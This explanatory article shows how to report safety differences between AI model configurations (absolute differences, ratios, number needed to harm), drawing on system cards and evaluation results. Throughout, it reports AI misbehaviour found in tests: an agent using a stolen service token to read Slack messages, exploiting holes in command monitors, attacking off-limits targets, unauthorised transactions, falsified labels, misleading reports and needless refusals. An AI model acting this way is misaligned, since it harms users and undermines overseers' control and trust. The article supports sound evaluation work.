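# How to report safety differences between AI configurations: absolute differences, relative risks, odds ratios, number needed to harm and expected incidents

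## Comparing the failure rates of two AI configurations

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of occasions on which it does something unwanted, such as giving a dangerous answer or deleting a file without permission. Developers measure it before they release a new or changed model, and compare it with the rate of the version they mean to replace. They can report the change as a difference in percentage points, a ratio, an odds ratio, the number of uses it takes for the worse version to produce one extra failure, or an expected number of incidents. Most of these measures come from medicine and epidemiology, where researchers compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, and usually call a failure rate a "risk". The arithmetic is the same for AI, but it is harder to decide exactly which two configurations to compare, what to count as a failure and what to divide by.

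### What goes into a failure rate

A configuration is a particular version of a model together with its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), its tools, a setting for how much it reasons before answering, and safeguards such as filters that block some outputs. Changing any one of these can change the failure rate, so what people usually call comparing models is comparing configurations.

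The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report that OpenAI published with the model in September, describes tests of several models in realistic workplace applications, such as email and project management. OpenAI measured how often the models caused outcomes like an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so 18.8% of the time. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. With a similar policy, Astra's rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without a policy, but less than three times Astra's with one.

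Smaller changes to a configuration can have larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the task description didn't mention internet access, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, for instance by offering malicious code to an open-source project. It did so in 2 of 500 samples after the institute reworded the description to rule out internet access more explicitly.

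A model's name does not identify its configuration either. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, the July versions stayed in use in some products, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models at once. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations of the August release at the lowest reasoning settings, where most use takes place, but several alignment results in the Astra card are for maximum reasoning effort. A reader who compares the two documents' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be comparing different versions at different settings.

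A failure is the unwanted outcome that a test counts, and someone has to define what qualifies. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use a second model to block risky commands. OpenAI tested what the agent does after such a block, and counted it as a failure if the agent either retried nearly the same command or exploited a hole in the blocking system. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol did one or the other in 5% of runs, but exploited a hole in only 0.3%. A reader who takes 5% as the rate of breaking through the safeguard overstates that rate by a factor of about 17. Once the definition is fixed, a grader (a person or another model) applies it to each output.

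The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of units of exposure. The unit can be a prompt, an attempt, a task, a conversation, a user or a week, and the choice can greatly change the rate. OpenAI tested "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, by sending each of 100 simulated agents 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. No attack succeeded. If one had, the failure rate would have been 1 in 100 agents, 1 in 50,000 emails or 1 in 16,600 attack emails. The rate per attack email is useful for judging how well an agent copes with a single attack, while the rate per agent shows how often an agent under heavy attack fails.

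A comparison also needs a baseline, which is the failure rate of the configuration that the other is compared against. A failure rate of 0.06% may be a large improvement or a serious regression, depending on the previous model's rate on the same tasks and under the same definition of failure. Readers also can't interpret a statement such as "half as many failures" without knowing the baseline.

### The GPT-6 Astra comparison

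The Astra card also contains a comparison that gives the number of tasks and the number of failures for both models, which is enough to calculate every measure. Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra would misbehave less than Sol when its own staff used it in Codex. It used deployment simulation, which re-runs past real tasks with the new model to estimate its failure rate before release. If OpenAI had instead waited and compared the two models' logs, staff might have given the new model different work, which would have mixed the change of model with a change of tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method most fully. They take a real conversation, keep everything up to one of the user's messages,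 discard what the old model did next and let the new model respond.

For the Astra comparison, OpenAI used past Codex tasks from inside the company that had at least one tool call (such as running a command or reading a file) and for which it could recover the conversation and the state of the workspace. It held the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce a new final turn. In coding work, a turn can include many commands between the user's message and the agent's closing report.

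Those commands need something to act on. Williams and colleagues point out that giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Another language model therefore simulated the tools. It produced plausible responses to each command and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. To check how realistic this was, OpenAI showed a judge model the original turn and Astra's re-run and asked which was real. The judge picked the re-run as real 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

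An automated monitor then examined each final turn, including the model's written reasoning, and gave it a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Most misbehaviour in coding is mild, such as overstating how well a fix worked. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, so "severity 3 or higher" here means severity 3.

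In one of Astra's flagged turns, the user had asked it to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found the service's secret access token, and used it to read Slack messages as if Astra were that service. Nothing in the conversation gave Astra permission to take the token.

The two configurations are Sol and Astra, each running in the production version of Codex. A failure is a monitor flag at severity 3 or higher, and the unit of exposure is one past task (strictly, its final turn). Over 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times at that severity, giving failure rates of 0.135% and 0.063%. Sol's rate is the baseline. Because both models faced the same tasks, a difference in workload cannot explain the gap, but the counts are small enough that chance can still account for part of it.

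A flag is not a confirmed incident. The tools were simulated, so nobody lost data or had their messages read. The monitor can also flag an innocent action or miss a bad one. When OpenAI tested Astra under different time limits for the dots product, people reviewed two flagged runs, one in the test of blocked commands and one in a hacking test, and judged both to be false alarms. Williams and colleagues say their own rates come from measurement procedures that "may be imperfect", and the 73 and the 34 should be read the same way. Flags may also occur at different rates in real use.

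The result also depends on using severity 3 as the cutoff. At severity 1 or 2, the monitor flagged Sol on 19.46% of tasks and Astra on 13.62%. This 30% relative reduction is smaller than the one at severity 3, but the absolute reduction is larger, at nearly 6 tasks per 100 compared with fewer than 1 per 1,000. Flags for searching for credentials, however, increased.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, on the other hand, looks fairly stable. OpenAI later ran the same kind of simulation for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the Astra family, on 50,319 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, again the baseline, received 66 flags (0.131%), close to its earlier rate. GPT-6 Sol received 42 (0.083%), or 36% fewer.

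Even a stable baseline can make a new model look too good if the older model was worse than its predecessors, and there is some reason to think this happened here. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates stayed low. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort was part of the cause, and observed that system prompts urging persistence could strengthen the effect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was, in turn, more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of the tests run before its release. Some of Astra's improvement may therefore only reverse these earlier declines. It is hard to say how much, because the severity levels in the GPT-5.6 card are not directly comparable with those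 in earlier cards, so the comparisons can't simply be combined.

### Five measures from the same counts

The counts for Sol and Astra yield all of the following.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | One minus the relative risk, which is Astra's failure rate divided by Sol's | 53% fewer flags |
| Absolute risk difference | Sol's failure rate minus Astra's | 0.07 percentage points |
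| Odds ratio | Astra's odds of a flag (flagged tasks divided by unflagged tasks) divided by Sol's odds | 0.47 |
| Number needed to harm | One divided by the absolute risk difference: the tasks that must go to Sol instead of Astra to produce one extra flag | one extra flag per 1,390 tasks |
| Difference in expected count | The absolute risk difference multiplied by a volume of use, here a million tasks | 719 fewer flags per million tasks |

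OpenAI reported the first of these, and readers can calculate the other four from the counts. The last row applies to real use only if the simulated rates also apply there.

The measures in the table are equally accurate, but they carry different information. Suppose the monitor had flagged a hundred times as many turns, 7,300 for Sol and 3,400 for Astra, on the same 54,218 tasks. Astra would still have 53% fewer flags, but the absolute difference would be about 7.2 percentage points, and Sol would produce one extra flag every 14 tasks instead of every 1,390. A coding agent that oversteps badly on one task in seven or eight is much less safe than one that does so on one task in 743, yet the relative reduction is the same in both cases. A reader can convert "53% fewer" into any of the other four measures only with the baseline rate, which here is 0.135%.

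### Who acts on the numbers

The people who decide on a release have the fullest information. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. For GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the group worked from an internal safeguards report with details that OpenAI left out of the public card. Such a committee has to judge both whether the new configuration improves on the old one and whether the remaining failures are tolerable, because Astra's remaining failures could be intolerable even if it halved Sol's failure rate.

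A company choosing a model wants to know how many failures to expect in its own work, so it needs a rate that it can multiply by its own volume. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary for enterprise buyers, described the result more loosely, as roughly half as many high-severity flags as Sol across more than 54,000 tasks.

Regulators have to hold many developers to one standard, so the choice of baseline is a practical problem for them. If they required each new model to halve its predecessor's failure rate, the developer whose last model was worst would be allowed the highest rate. Setting the same maximum failure rate for every developer avoids this, provided that they all count the same failures over the same unit.

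The public mostly gets the ratio. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary released on the same day as the card, gives the result as "roughly half as many flags", without the counts or the rates. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) repeated the phrase a week later. Someone who knows only that phrase and that there were 54,000 tasks cannot tell whether Sol had 73 flags or 7,300.

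## Absolute risk difference and number needed to harm

Written out in full, the absolute risk difference between configurations A and B is:

absolute risk difference = (failures of A ÷ exposures of A) − (failures of B ÷ exposures of B)

Small differences are easier to read per 10,000 units. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, 0.072 percentage points, is 7.2 flags per 10,000 tasks. Writers also have to state the order of subtraction. Subtracting the old model's rate from the new model's gives a negative number when the new model is safer. Medical researchers usually subtract in the opposite order, so that a benefit is positive, and call the result the absolute risk reduction.

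*Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* (de Moel-Mandel, 2022) describes an imaginary trial in which 20 of 100 people on a placebo fall ill, compared with 12 of 100 who receive the treatment. This is an absolute risk reduction of 8 percentage points and a relative reduction of 40%. If the relative reduction stays at 40%, the absolute reduction grows with the baseline risk, from 0.8 percentage points when the baseline is 2% to 16 points when it is 40%.

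The baseline failure rate also limits the absolute risk reduction an AI safeguard can achieve. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the written approval policy cut Sol's failure rate by 10.8 percentage points and Astra's by only 0.4. Astra's rate started at 3.4%, so even a perfect policy could have cut it by at most 3.4 points.

An absolute difference therefore depends on both how well a safeguard works and how high the risk is without it, so it can rank two safeguards differently than a relative reduction does. De Moel-Mandel gives an example from the first trials of the COVID-19 vaccines. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine had a larger relative reduction than the AstraZeneca–Oxford vaccine (95% versus 67%) but a smaller absolute reduction (0.84 versus 1.3 percentage points), because people in the AstraZeneca trial faced a higher risk of infection.

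### Adding differences across groups

The absolute difference is convenient because multiplying it by a number of uses gives the number of failures avoided or added, as long as the rates hold for those uses.

Differences also add up across groups. Suppose a chat service handles 900,000 conversations a month in English and 100,000 in other languages. A new model produces 10 fewer failures per 100,000 English conversations, but 60 more per 100,000 in the other languages. That makes 90 fewer failures in English and 60 more elsewhere, for a net reduction of 30 per million conversations. In general, the overall difference is the average of the group differences, with each group weighted by its share of use:

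overall difference = 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 60 = −3 per 100,000

Unlike combining ratios, this calculation needs no baseline rates. If failures fell by half in English and rose by a fifth in other languages, we couldn't tell whether the total went up or down without knowing how many failures each group had before. However, adding the differences assumes that both configurations face the same mix of languages. If the mix changes along with the model, the overall difference includes the effect of both changes.

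In this example the total improves while users of other languages get a worse model. Developers who publish only the overall difference hide this, so they also need to report the difference for each group.

### Google's model cards

Google gives most of its automated safety results as absolute differences. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on five automated tests. Three of the tests look for violations of Google's safety policies. Violations fell by 0.4 percentage points in response to text prompts, rose by 5.4 points in response to prompts in several languages, and did not change in response to images. The other two tests cover tone, which improved by 0.2 points, and needless refusals, which rose by 1.1 points. The card doesn't give either model's actual rate on any of these tests, or the number of prompts.

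Google writes that safety in non-English languages "regressed slightly". Whether an increase of 5.4 percentage points is slight depends on the missing baseline. If Gemini 3.7 Flash violated the policies on 1% of the multilingual prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 6.4%, more than six times as often. If the old rate was 40%, the new one is 45.4%, a relative increase of about 14%, though the 40% would then be more worrying than the increase. The published figure establishes only that the new model produces 54 extra violations per 1,000 test prompts.

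A difference puts a lower limit on the higher of the two rates. Because no rate can be below zero, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have violated the policies on at least 5.4% of the multilingual prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports a much larger change, a fall of 21.7 points in the image test, so the older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, must have failed at least 21.7% of that test. The new model's rate could be anything from zero to 78.3%.

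Readers also need the rates to judge how much of a difference could be due to chance. Suppose Google had run each model on 500 multilingual prompts. If the starting rate were 1%, violations would rise from 5 to 32, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences the data leave plausible) would run from 3.1 to 7.7 points. If it were 40%, violations would rise from 200 to 227, and the interval would run from −0.7 to 11.5 points. Rates near 50% vary more from sample to sample, so the same 5.4-point rise would be clear evidence of a regression in the first case but compatible with no change in the second.

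The overall change in violations also depends on which languages people use. If the text test represents English conversations, the multilingual test represents all others, and both differences hold in ordinary use, a service would see more violations overall if more than about 7% of its conversations were not in English. This is only an illustration, because safety tests usually contain far more provocative prompts than ordinary traffic does, but it shows that a small share of non-English use can be enough for the larger difference to outweigh the smaller one.

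#### From "%" to "pp"

Google's most explicit definition of its notation is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), from June of that year, which says that a decrease means a reduction in "violation rates" compared with the older model. The eight later cards discussed here omit that sentence but keep an introductory line that describes the scores as increases or decreases "in performance", which is confusing in a table where a minus sign means an improvement. For example, the text safety result in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is "-10.4%", which means fewer violations, but a reader who relied on the introductory line could take it for a drop in safety. Google used colour to mark which changes were improvements.

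The percent sign also caused confusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) gives the change in text violations as "-3.1%". If the old rate was 10%, a fall of 3.1 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%, whereas a relative fall of 3.1% would bring it only to 9.69%. The introduction describes the changes as "absolute", so the figure means percentage points, but a reader who looks only at the table can't know that.

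The May 2026 card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), still used the percent sign. In July, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) added "percentage point increase/decrease" to the column heading and "Lower is better" beside the safety figures, but kept the percent signs in the cells. The August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), has "pp" in the cells, as does the September card. The unit and direction are now clear, but the cards still omit the baseline.

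Google's written summaries don't always match its tables. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Google DeepMind, 2026) says that the model "outperforms" its predecessor on safety, although violations rose in two of the three safety tests, by 0.10 and 0.11 points, and fell by 0.33 points in the third. All three changes are so small that they may be noise, and nobody outside Google can check without the number of prompts.

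The table gives the results as Google printed them.

| Model and date | Compared with | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +8.7% | +1.55% | +12.9% | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | -10.4% | +0.2% | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | -3.1% | +0.1% | -2.3% | -10.4% |
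| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10% | +0.11% | -0.33% | -0.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, March 2026 | 2.5 Flash-Lite | -1.18% | -1.84% | -21.7% | -14.41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | -3.9% | -2.6% | 0% | +0.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | -1.35% | -5.45% | 0% | +0.25% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17pp | -0.48pp | No change | +0.84pp |
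| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | -0.4pp | +5.4pp | 0.0pp | +1.1pp |

#### Comparability and false positives

Absolute differences can be added across successive releases, just as they can across groups. From Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the multilingual changes are −5.45, −0.48 and +5.4 points, which sum to −0.53. By this sum, the September model reversed nearly all of the improvement from the previous two releases. Needless refusals rose in each of the last four Flash releases, by about 3 points in total, and Google described their rate as low each time.

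These sums are only valid if the tests stayed the same, and Google warns that they didn't. Each of the nine cards includes a notice that its results come from "improved evaluations" and are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. If Google published both models' rates, readers could at least see how much changing the tests affects the results. For instance, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have one multilingual rate in its own card and another in the September card, where it is the baseline. Since the model would be the same, any gap between the two rates would come from the test or from chance.

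Google also cautions that it expects some variation in its automated results. Its staff reviewed the flagged content and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. According to the June 2025 card, the losses were mostly in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

This is only partly reassuring. False positives that occur at the same rate in both models cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other, so they can explain the 5.4-point difference only if the new model triggered more of them than the old one. "Overwhelmingly" is also imprecise. It could mean that one in twenty of the extra violations was real and serious, which would be almost 3 per 1,000 multilingual prompts.

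Google holds models to a fixed level for child safety. Specialist teams test each model by hand, and Gemini 3.8 Flash met the "required launch thresholds". The model card does not give the thresholds or the model's results.

### Number needed to harm

The number needed to harm is the reciprocal of the absolute risk difference. It comes from the number needed to treat, which is the number of patients who must receive a treatment to prevent one bad outcome. Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) proposed the number needed to treat in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment* as a way for doctors to think about the benefit of a drug. In the imaginary trial with risks of 20% and 12%, it is 1/0.08 = 12.5, so about 13 patients need the treatment for one of them to avoid the disease. Cook and Sackett (1995) observed in *The number needed to treat* that researchers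 usually expressed benefits in relative terms, and argued that the number needed to treat was more meaningful for clinical decisions.

When a treatment causes harm, the same arithmetic gives the number needed to harm. De Moel-Mandel cites a study of COVID-19 vaccination in which people aged 12 to 39 were 3.75 times as likely to develop heart inflammation in the three weeks after a dose. The absolute increase was about 6 cases per million doses, so the number needed to harm is about 167,000 doses.

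Sol received a flag about once every 743 tasks, but people can easily misread the number needed to harm for Sol compared with Astra, 1,390 tasks, as the rate at which Sol fails. Over 1,390 tasks, one would expect about 1.9 flags for Sol and 0.9 for Astra, and the number needed to harm describes only the difference of one flag. It also has the main weakness of the absolute difference, because a change from 0.07% to zero and a change from 50.07% to 50% give the same result.

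None of the nine Google cards gives a number needed to harm, but readers can calculate it from the differences. The 5.4-point rise in multilingual violations means about one extra violation per 19 test prompts, which sounds larger than Google's description suggests.

#### The unit

A number needed to harm can't be interpreted without its unit of exposure. "One extra failure per 200" could refer to prompts, conversations, users or weeks of use, which imply very different levels of risk. An extra failure per 200 prompts might affect a busy user every few days. If the unit were a user followed for a year, a team of 200 would expect one extra failure over that year.

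Converting tasks into time requires knowing how people use the system. For someone who gives a coding agent 100 tasks a week, 1,390 tasks is about 14 weeks of work. For a company whose staff together run 10,000 tasks a day, it is a little over three hours of a 24-hour day. A reader who sees only "1,390" may assume the number is large enough to be safe, but that depends on the volume of tasks. A later section covers experiments that tested how well readers understand numbers of this kind.

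Unlike risk differences, numbers needed to harm also can't be averaged across groups. Suppose half of a service's tasks have one extra failure per 100 and the other half have one extra failure per 10,000. The average of the two numbers needed to harm is 5,050, but the correct overall figure is 198, which is the reciprocal of the average difference (the average of 1% and 0.01%, or 0.505%). Averaging the two numbers obscures the fact that the riskier half produces almost all the extra failures.

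#### When the difference may be zero

The number needed to harm works worst when the data don't show which configuration is safer. Suppose a developer tests two configurations on 4,200 tasks each. The first fails 126 times (3.0%) and the second 105 times (2.5%). The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. The first configuration is probably riskier, but it could also be slightly safer.

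The number needed to harm is 1/0.005, or 200. Taking the reciprocals of the two limits of the risk difference does not give a valid interval for it. The reciprocals are 1/0.012 = 83 and 1/(−0.002) = −500, and the range from −500 to 83 does not contain the estimate of 200. This happens because the interval for the risk difference includes zero, where the reciprocal is undefined.

| Difference in percentage points | Number needed to harm |
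|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0 | infinite |
| −0.01 | −10,000 |
| −0.1 | −1,000 |
| −0.2 | −500 |

As the difference shrinks, the number of tasks needed to produce one extra failure grows, and at zero no number is enough. Below zero, the first configuration is safer, and the number needed to harm is negative. Its absolute value is the number of tasks needed to avoid one failure. The interval therefore runs from 83 through 200 to infinity, and then from minus infinity to −500. The data make values between −500 and 83 implausible.

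The simplest solution is to report the interval for the difference, where zero is an ordinary value. A developer who still wants to use the reciprocal can write that the first configuration may cause up to one extra failure per 83 tasks or prevent up to one per 500. Reporting only "200" would be misleading because it implies that the harm is established.

In the Astra comparison, the interval for the difference does exclude zero. If the two models' results are treated as independent, it runs from about 0.035 to 0.109 percentage points, and the number needed to harm runs from about 910 to 2,900 tasks. (OpenAI ran both models on the same tasks, so the interval would be narrower if the monitor flagged both models on some of the same tasks.) Taking the reciprocal still makes a symmetrical interval lopsided, because the upper limit of the number needed to harm is about three times as far from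 the estimate of 1,390 as the lower limit is.

### The cost in needless refusals

Safeguards that prevent failures usually also block some harmless requests. Absolute differences let us compare the two effects. For example, a filter might cut harmful answers from 20 to 5 per 100,000 conversations but raise needless refusals from 200 to 580. It would prevent 15 failures and add 380 needless refusals, or about 25 needless refusals for each failure prevented.

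The relative changes don't show how many needless refusals the filter adds for each failure it prevents. Failures fall by 75% and refusals rise by 190%. Dividing 190 by 75 gives about 2.5, which has no useful meaning because the two percentages have different baselines. The numbers needed give the right answer, though less directly. The filter has to screen about 6,670 conversations to prevent one failure, and it adds one needless refusal for every 263 conversations. Dividing 6,670 by 263 again gives about 25 needless refusals per prevented failure.

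Whether this is a good trade depends on what the failures are. Having twenty-five people rephrase a question is a small inconvenience if it prevents one answer that helps somebody make a weapon. If the failure is a rude remark, most users would probably prefer no filter.

The division is valid only if both rates come from the same traffic. Developers often measure violations on prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, and refusals on a different set. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro reports a fall of 10.4 points in text violations and a rise of 3.7 points in needless refusals. Dividing these gives 0.36 needless refusals per violation prevented, but the ratio may not hold in real use, because Google tests refusals on "borderline prompts", which may not be as common as the prompts it uses to test violations.

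Suppose that, in real use, 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a request like those in the violation test, and 1 in 100 contains a borderline request. A million conversations would then include 100 requests like those in the test, and the new model would prevent about 10 violations. They would also include 10,000 borderline requests, and the new model would add 370 needless refusals. That is about 36 needless refusals per violation prevented, a hundred times the figure from the simple division. The ratio would change with other assumptions about traffic, and the card has no information about how common either kind of request is.

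A developer can avoid the problem by running the filter on a random sample of real conversations and checking both what it blocks and what it lets through. Because failures are rare, the sample has to be large. If the figures for the imaginary filter came from two samples of 100,000 conversations each, with 20 failures in one and 5 in the other, the number prevented could plausibly be from about 5 to 25. There would then be between 15 and 73 refusals per failure prevented, and allowing for chance in the number of refusals would widen that range.

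The average number of extra refusals per failure prevented can also be much lower than the number for the last few failures. Most filters have an adjustable threshold, and a looser setting might have cut failures from 20 to 8 while raising refusals from 200 to 350. That would be 150 extra refusals to prevent 12 failures, or about 13 per failure. Moving from there to the stricter setting prevents 3 more failures and adds 230 refusals, or about 77 per failure. A developer choosing between the two settings should look at the 77, because the average of 25 includes the failures that the looser setting would have prevented anyway, with fewer extra refusals for each.

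## Relative risk and "times less likely"

Dividing one failure rate by the other, instead of subtracting, gives the relative risk:

relative risk = failure rate of the new configuration ÷ baseline failure rate

relative reduction = 1 − relative risk

For Astra and Sol, the relative risk is 0.063% ÷ 0.135%, or 0.47, which gives the 53% reduction OpenAI reported. Both models had the same number of tasks, so dividing the counts (34 ÷ 73) gives the same answer. A relative risk above 1 means the new configuration fails more often. At 3, it fails three times as often, or 200% more often.

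A ratio can show a large proportional difference between two small rates. The gap between the two models is only 0.07 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss, but Sol received more than twice as many flags. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, gives the example of a risk that rises by 2 percentage points. A rise from 58% to 60% may not matter much, but a rise from 1% to 3% triples the risk.

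A ratio doesn't show how large the underlying risks are. Halving a failure rate of 40% and halving one of 0.004% both count as "50% fewer failures", though the first prevents 200,000 failures per million uses and the second prevents 20. For this reason, Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, call relative risks "opaque". In their example of breast cancer screening, "25% fewer deaths" and "one fewer death per 1,000 women" describe the same data. Together these imply that deaths fall from 4 to 3 per 1,000, which a reader can't work out from the 25% alone.

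### Direction

The same result can be expressed as different numbers depending on the baseline. Astra received 53% fewer flags than Sol, so Sol received 2.1 times as many as Astra, or 115% more. Percentages are especially confusing because a reduction can't exceed 100%, while an increase has no limit. If failures fall by 90% in one release and rise by 90% in the next, they end up at 19% of their original level.

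The wording can also mislead. Taken literally, "2.1 times fewer" is impossible, because subtracting the baseline once already leaves zero, so readers have to interpret it as "divided by 2.1". "Three times more likely" could literally mean four times as likely, but writers nearly always mean "three times as likely", which is the clearer wording.

The direction of comparison matters most when someone averages ratios. Suppose a new model halves the failures in a coding test and doubles them in a browsing test. Its relative risks are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so it seems 25% worse than the old model. With the new model as the baseline, the old model's relative risks are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so the old model seems 25% worse. Higgins and colleagues use the same pair of numbers to explain why statisticians average the logarithms of ratios instead, which gives an average ratio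 of 1 in both directions.

### Counting failures or successes

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In OpenAI's internal test of these attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, a relative increase of 3.7%. The share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold decrease. The absolute difference is 3.56 percentage points in both cases.

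*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, notes that "there are, in fact, two risk ratios", one for successes and one for failures. The ratio for successes can't rise much when a model already succeeds most of the time. Starting from a 96.23% success rate, a model could gain at most 3.9% more successes, so Astra's 3.7% is nearly the maximum.

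Higgins and colleagues suggest counting whichever outcome is less common, which in most AI safety tests is the failure. Some evidence from medicine also supports this choice. In trials of treatments meant to prevent a harm, the ratio for the harm varies less between studies than the ratio for avoiding it.

However, ratios of small failure rates are sensitive to rounding. If OpenAI had rounded the two robustness figures to one decimal place, the failure rates would have been 3.8% and 0.2%, and the ratio would have been 19. If it had rounded them to whole percentages, the failure rates would have been 4% and 0%, and the ratio would have been undefined.

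The choice also lets a writer make an improvement look large and a regression look small. In OpenAI's tests on biology requests, GPT-6 Sol gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of the most severe requests, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but needlessly refused 3.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. OpenAI described the first change as substantial and the second as "modest". If both results are counted as failures, unsafe responses fell by 96% and needless refusals more than tripled. A developer who counted successes for the second result could write, just as accurately, that the model accepted 2.5% fewer harmless requests. OpenAI published the rates for both models, so readers can check these figures.

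Brown and de Barra describe a similar practice in health communication, which they call mismatched reporting. A US task force wrote that a bowel cancer screening procedure reduced the risk of death by 59%, but that perforation, its main harm, occurred in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations. Readers can't compare the two figures because the benefit is given as a relative reduction and the harm as an absolute risk.

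### A zero in the denominator

OpenAI gave its models difficult hacking challenges and planted easier targets that they were not supposed to attack in the surrounding test system. At maximum reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's risk relative to Sol is therefore 0, a 100% reduction, but Sol's risk relative to Astra is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

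Medical statisticians often get round this by adding 0.5 to the counts of failures and non-failures in both groups. Here the result would depend almost entirely on the number of runs. With 100 runs per model, Sol would appear about 112 times as likely to attack as Astra. With 1,000 runs and the same percentages, it would appear about 1,109 times as likely.

"100% fewer" is at least defined, but it doesn't show how large the original risk was. The table shows the results of OpenAI's workplace tests by type of outcome, for both models without the written approval policy.

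| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate ÷ Astra's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 5.6 | 31.2 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | undefined | 8.1 |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | undefined | 2.9 |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | undefined | 0.8 |
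| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | undefined | 0.4 |

The last four rows all show a 100% reduction, although the absolute fall in security weakening is 20 times as large as the fall in circumventing restrictions. Among the first three rows, external communication has the largest ratio, but unauthorised transactions have by far the largest absolute difference.

A tester may need many runs to be able to report a ratio at all. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had Astra and Sol label data in a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100, so Sol did it about 212 times as often. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times too, there is about an 84% chance that it would have seen no falsified labels from Astra. It could not then have calculated a ratio, because it would have had to divide by zero. The real rate can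 be above zero even when a test finds no cases, and a later section explains how to put a limit on it.

### Multiples without rates

For two of its deception tests, OpenAI gives only a multiple in the text and leaves the rates to the charts beside it. One test measures how often a model makes misleading claims in its final report on a coding task, such as saying it ran a check when it didn't. Sol's rate "exceeds that of Astra by 4x". The other test gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but with a broken search tool, and counts how often the model fails to admit that the tool is broken. Sol's rate on this test exceeds Astra's "by 10x". (Strictly, exceeding a rate by 4x would make it five times as high, but OpenAI presumably means four.) Anyone who quotes these sentences passes on the multiples without the rates.

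A multiple puts an upper limit on the lower of the two failure rates. Sol can't have failed more than 100% of the time, so Astra's failure rate was at most 25% in the coding test and 10% in the search test. It could have been anywhere below those limits, since "4x" could mean 40% for Sol and 10% for Astra, or 0.4% and 0.1%.

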